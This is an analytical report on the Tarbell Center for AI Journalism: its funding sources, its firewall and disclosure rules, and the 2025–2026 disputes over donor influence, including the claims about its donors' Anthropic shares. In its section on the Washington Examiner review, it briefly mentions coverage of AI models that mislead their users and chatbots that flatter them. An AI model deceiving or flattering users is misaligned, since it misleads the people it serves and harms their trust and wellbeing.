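Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His latest grant was $807,000 in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports effective altruist projects. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. NBC News has disclosed the institute's support for Tarbell in a story by one of the center's fellows.

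Coefficient Giving's share is hard to confirm. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed its 2023 grant as $575,000. A later copy of the same announcement, in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, lists $999,000, with an explanation that the amount changed in February 2025. Press reports have put Coefficient Giving's total at about $4.7 million, some $18.4 million less than Trace's figure. The difference probably comes from grants made in 2026, because Tarbell was still trying to raise $6.4 million for its expansion in September 2025 and could promise $10 million to newsrooms alone a year later. But without a published grant that accounts for the difference, the higher total depends on Trace's figure.

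Trace also makes smaller errors, overcounting some funding and missing some. According to Longterm Wiki, the 2022 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for Training for Good's staff and for trainees in AI governance as well as journalism, so only part of it went to the fellowship. Trace omits several donors listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the Casey and Family Foundation. These errors are unlikely to change the main finding that Tarbell depends overwhelmingly on one grantmaker.

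In its announcement of the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy placed the fellowship within its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". This suggests that it wanted more than additional reporting on technology, but it doesn't show that anyone told fellows what to write.

In September 2026 Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. Trace still counts this money. It was about 0.1% of what Tarbell had received, whereas giving up Coefficient Giving's money would close most of Tarbell's programmes.

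### Rules on independence and disclosure

Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Fellows and their editors control the reporting, and newsrooms that receive grants make all the editorial decisions. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. It refuses anonymous gifts above that amount, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The Examination, by comparison, names donors who give $5,000 or more.

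These rules are close to normal practice for nonprofit newsrooms, and they deal well with the crudest danger, a donor who wants a story changed. They are weaker on disclosure to readers. Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, as Abu-Fadel reported, so the wording and placement of the note depend largely on each newsroom. As at Future Perfect, a firewall also doesn't limit which subjects the funder chooses to pay for.

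### Results

By September 2025 Tarbell had supported more than 50 journalists, including 25 in fellowship placements. It reported that 42% of its full-time alumni, probably ten people or fewer given the number of placements, had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or were staying at their host newsroom for another year at Tarbell's expense.

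The stories Tarbell is proudest of cover a wide range of subjects. Time published "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI" and an article on experts' fears that AI could help engineer a pandemic, both close to its donors' concerns. Tarbell also supported an investigation of the arms maker Anduril's ambitions in Britain, a Wired feature on AI gambling agents and MIT Technology Review's series on AI's energy use. This range suggests that fellows and grantees don't write only about catastrophe. But Tarbell picked these examples for a fundraising appeal, so they don't show how much of the work covers each subject.

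Most of the published assessments of Tarbell come from donors in the AI safety world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation after several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him. He found that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He stressed that he didn't mean they shared his opinions. His praise is specific and believable, but he had his own conflict of interest, because he was directing money to an organisation that pays reporters who interview him.

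Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted he hadn't done many calculations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI safety charities for donors, was less sure the field needed more money. In November 2025 he wrote that he never had trouble finding tech reporting to read, and wondered whether people trying to do this work needed fellowships. He still thought Tarbell was "pretty unique" and would have been fine with giving it much more money. None of the three compared fellows' articles with what the same newsrooms would have published without them.

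## The disputes over Tarbell's influence, 2025 and 2026

Critics of the Tarbell Center say its donors believe AI is dangerous and pay for reporters who will spread that belief. They also say its two largest donors have a financial interest, because both were early investors in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and could gain from coverage that hurts Anthropic's rivals or leads to rules that suit it. The accusation about donors' beliefs came first, and it reached a wide audience in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI.

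### The NBC News story

In 2025, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote in a widely shared post that October that he had received two, one addressed to Encode and one to himself. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported on 14 October that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

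The fellow's article, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), was out by 15 October. It reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, which they considered far too broad and probably meant to intimidate them. OpenAI suggested that the groups had some connection to Musk. The critics in the story included the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's smaller donors.

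In December 2025, Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about who had paid the reporter. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC News then quietly added a disclosure of the connection to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor on the complaint.

OpenAI was right that readers needed the disclosure, because the institute was a party to the dispute and its money, through Tarbell, helped pay the reporter describing it. But the tie is no reason to doubt the central facts. Krietzberg covered the subpoenas separately, and Kwon disputed their purpose, not their existence. OpenAI's objection to outside money in newsrooms was also awkward, because OpenAI pays some of Tarbell's hosts through licensing deals.

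Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Semafor that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He found it "telling that OpenAI is attempting to discredit independent reporting" instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, communications director at Tarbell's main funder, Coefficient Giving, said the grantmaker had no involvement in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media stressed that fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors, but none would speak on the record. An unnamed executive at another Tarbell partner accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

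Tani thought the fellows had produced interesting work and real scoops, but he advised editors to "think twice" before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view of such a big story. His main reason was the public's very low trust in the media, and he didn't accuse any fellow of slanting a story. He also disclosed that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

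His advice is reasonable for the sake of appearances, but an editor who follows it may have nobody to assign to the story. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived.

### The Washington Examiner's review

Around the time Tani started asking about Tarbell, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published its own review of the 2025 fellows' articles. The Examiner had made a similar complaint about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices and think tanks and also receives money from Coefficient Giving.

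The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent topics. It also listed stories about chatbots and self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, cheating, bigoted answers and data centres' energy use. It argued that many of these angles are popular with effective altruists who worry about AI.

The review doesn't give the number of articles the Examiner read, the share that dealt with each topic, or the rules for deciding that an article was negative. Many of the listed subjects, such as deepfakes, cheating students and electricity bills, are standard for any reporter who covers AI, including one with no interest in human extinction. Only the stories about models that deceive their users are close to the special concerns of Tarbell's donors.

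The bigger problem is that the Examiner had no comparison group. It did not look at what other AI reporters at Bloomberg, The Guardian or the Los Angeles Times wrote in the same months, so it can't separate the effect of Tarbell's funding from the ordinary habits of those newsrooms. A fairer test would compare fellows with staff reporters on the same desk, using readers who sort the articles by subject and tone without knowing which writers are fellows. Even then, a difference could mean either that Tarbell changed how the fellows write or that it chose people who already thought that way.

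The Examiner conceded that a handful of the fellows' stories were about benefits of AI. In October 2025 the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese company had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study on how flattering chatbots might harm mental health. The Examiner took this as a sign that fellows who write positive stories often write negative ones too, though most people would expect a reporter to write both.

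It also argued that negative headlines attract more readers and often match what effective altruists fear. This weakens its case, because it means editors have a commercial reason to publish worrying stories about AI no matter who pays the reporter.

### Research on foundations and news

Academic studies of foundation-funded journalism are more useful than the Examiner's review for judging what a funder can change without interfering in a story. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed dozens of journalists, foundation staff and intermediaries who worked on nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to influence the content of stories directly, but that their money encouraged journalists to produce longer work, away from the daily news agenda, on themes the foundations wanted to support.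 The funding also brought journalists new tasks that had little to do with reporting.

In *The New Advertisers* (2019), also based on interviews, Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson argued that foundations now have some of the economic influence over nonprofit newsrooms that advertisers used to have, and that they use it to encourage the kinds of work they prefer. In *Can Foundations Solve the Journalism Crisis?* (2018), Rodney Benson examined how American nonprofit news organisations are funded. He warned that those that rely on grants for particular projects risk adopting their funders' priorities, and may be less able to investigate the subjects they themselves consider most important.

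None of these studies is about AI, and interviews are limited evidence because journalists may not notice that a grant has changed their judgement, or may not admit it if they do. The studies also can't show how much coverage would have differed without the money. Still, they agree on the main point, that a foundation can change what a newsroom covers without breaking its promise not to interfere.

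Tarbell's programme fits this pattern closely, because it pays for reporting on one subject. Whether this influence is harmful depends on how much attention AI deserves. Tarbell is correcting a mistake if newsrooms were neglecting a serious danger, but if they were already covering it about right, Tarbell is pushing AI ahead of other subjects that nobody subsidises. Most of what Crosson and Bajekal told Semafor doesn't address that question.

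### The Anthropic shares

The financial accusation became prominent in September 2026. On 14 September Kevin Bass, a critic of AI safety groups, published on social media what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argued that the foundation holding Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares also funds METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and groups that warn about AI, including Tarbell. In his account, the foundation has more to spend on warnings as Anthropic grows, and the warnings make Anthropic's models seem more important and help it get regulation it likes. "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution," he wrote. Three days later the Washington Examiner published the accusation in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

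The shareholdings are real. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. Bass estimated that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, but nobody has confirmed this. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the stake has certainly grown a great deal.

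Tarbell gets nearly all its money from these two investors, and the connection to Anthropic may soon become closer. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* said the grantmaker was a favourite of Anthropic's executives and would probably be one of the two main channels for such giving. Tarbell's biggest funder would then be spending money from people who run one of the companies Tarbell's fellows cover.

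This is a conflict of interest, but Bass claimed much more. He wrote that Tarbell "publishes" alarming articles in The Verge, Science and Time, although the newsrooms publish them. He also assumed that the donors' warnings serve their investment, but Moskovitz and Tuna were worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and in 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. Their Anthropic stake is in a nonprofit vehicle, so a higher share price gives them more to donate, not more to spend on themselves. Tarbell still has an indirect interest, since its largest funder would have more to give.

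It is also unclear whether frightening stories help Anthropic. The company sells the same kind of technology as OpenAI, and ABC News listed warnings about risks to humanity among the things unsettling the AI sector at the time of the stock market debut. Critics can reply that strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more than a company that already presents itself as careful. This is plausible, but it would also apply to OpenAI and Google, which are large enough to afford the lawyers.

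The two accusations lead to different predictions about the coverage. If donors' beliefs shaped the fellows' work, fellows should portray Anthropic's models as no less dangerous than other companies' models, but if donors' investments shaped it, they should criticise Anthropic less than OpenAI. Tani wrote that some fellows' stories had criticised both companies, which counts against the claim about investments, but he named none of them. Nobody has published a count of critical stories about each company.

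The critics' strongest argument is about disclosure. NBC News told its readers about a donor responsible for a small part of Tarbell's income. The donors who provide nearly all of that income have owned shares in Anthropic, so when a fellow writes about the company, readers should probably be told about the shares. A note that names only Tarbell would not disclose that investment.

### Transformer and Nvidia

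On 9 November 2026 Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Tarbell's publication Transformer, called for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to step down. *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026) did not mention Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November (Patience, 2026, *No Leather Jacket Required*), and its board reappointed him on 23 November.

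Some coverage presented the article as another example of Anthropic's investors using the press. But *As Multiple Affairs Emerge, Calls Grow for Jensen Huang to Resign* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by 11 November members of Congress from both parties, The Economist and the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow had made the same demand as Hashim, so people could reach that conclusion without Coefficient Giving's money. There is no sign that the funder asked for the article, and Transformer's rule didn't require a disclosure, since Nvidia isn't a funder.

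### Jasmine Sun's essay in The New York Times

The other November case involves an independent writer, Jasmine Sun, and a funder with a much smaller stake in Anthropic. In January Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, named her as one of nine reporters in residence, to cover the communities, values and subcultures behind the AI industry. The programme's advertisement, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered each reporter $8,000 a month for six months and $2,000 for travel, $50,000 in all. Residents were to publish about one piece a month and check in with the network's staff roughly twice a month. The network promised not to exercise editorial discretion over their work.

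Omidyar had bought its Anthropic shares two years earlier from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange. Its statement announcing the purchase gave the number as just under 50,000 shares and praised Anthropic's commitment to safety (Omidyar Network, 2024). ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported a price of $1.5 million, and just under 250,000 shares for Omidyar and two other foundations together. The figures agree if Omidyar counted only its own shares, because both work out at about $30 a share. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said he was "under no illusions" about how little influence the shares gave it, but he hoped to talk with Anthropic about the company's commitments.

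The Times announced on 17 November that Sun would write for its Opinion section, including a weekly newsletter about AI. The next day, as Anthropic set the price of its shares, the paper published her essay on what Anthropic's employees believe, based on a year of conversations with them. The Times did not disclose her Omidyar residency or a grant she had received from Tarbell. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese article that relies on a report by the American website ZeroHedge. The article valued Omidyar's shares at more than $55 million when trading opened.

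Crosson replied that Tarbell had not funded the essay. It had funded a story about data centres in August, and that story disclosed the support. Omidyar said its residents have full editorial independence. The Chinese article found no direct evidence that either funder had interfered with what Sun wrote.

Tarbell's part in this is minor, since it disclosed its grant on the story it paid for. Omidyar's payment is harder to dismiss. The residency ended in July, four months before the essay, but its subject was very close to the essay's. It also covered about half of the year in which Sun was talking to Anthropic's staff, so it may well have paid for some of that work. The $50,000 is also a lot of money for a freelance writer.

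The Times already discloses its lawsuit in stories about OpenAI. Applying the same standard to Sun would have taken one sentence about the residency and Omidyar's shares. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times.
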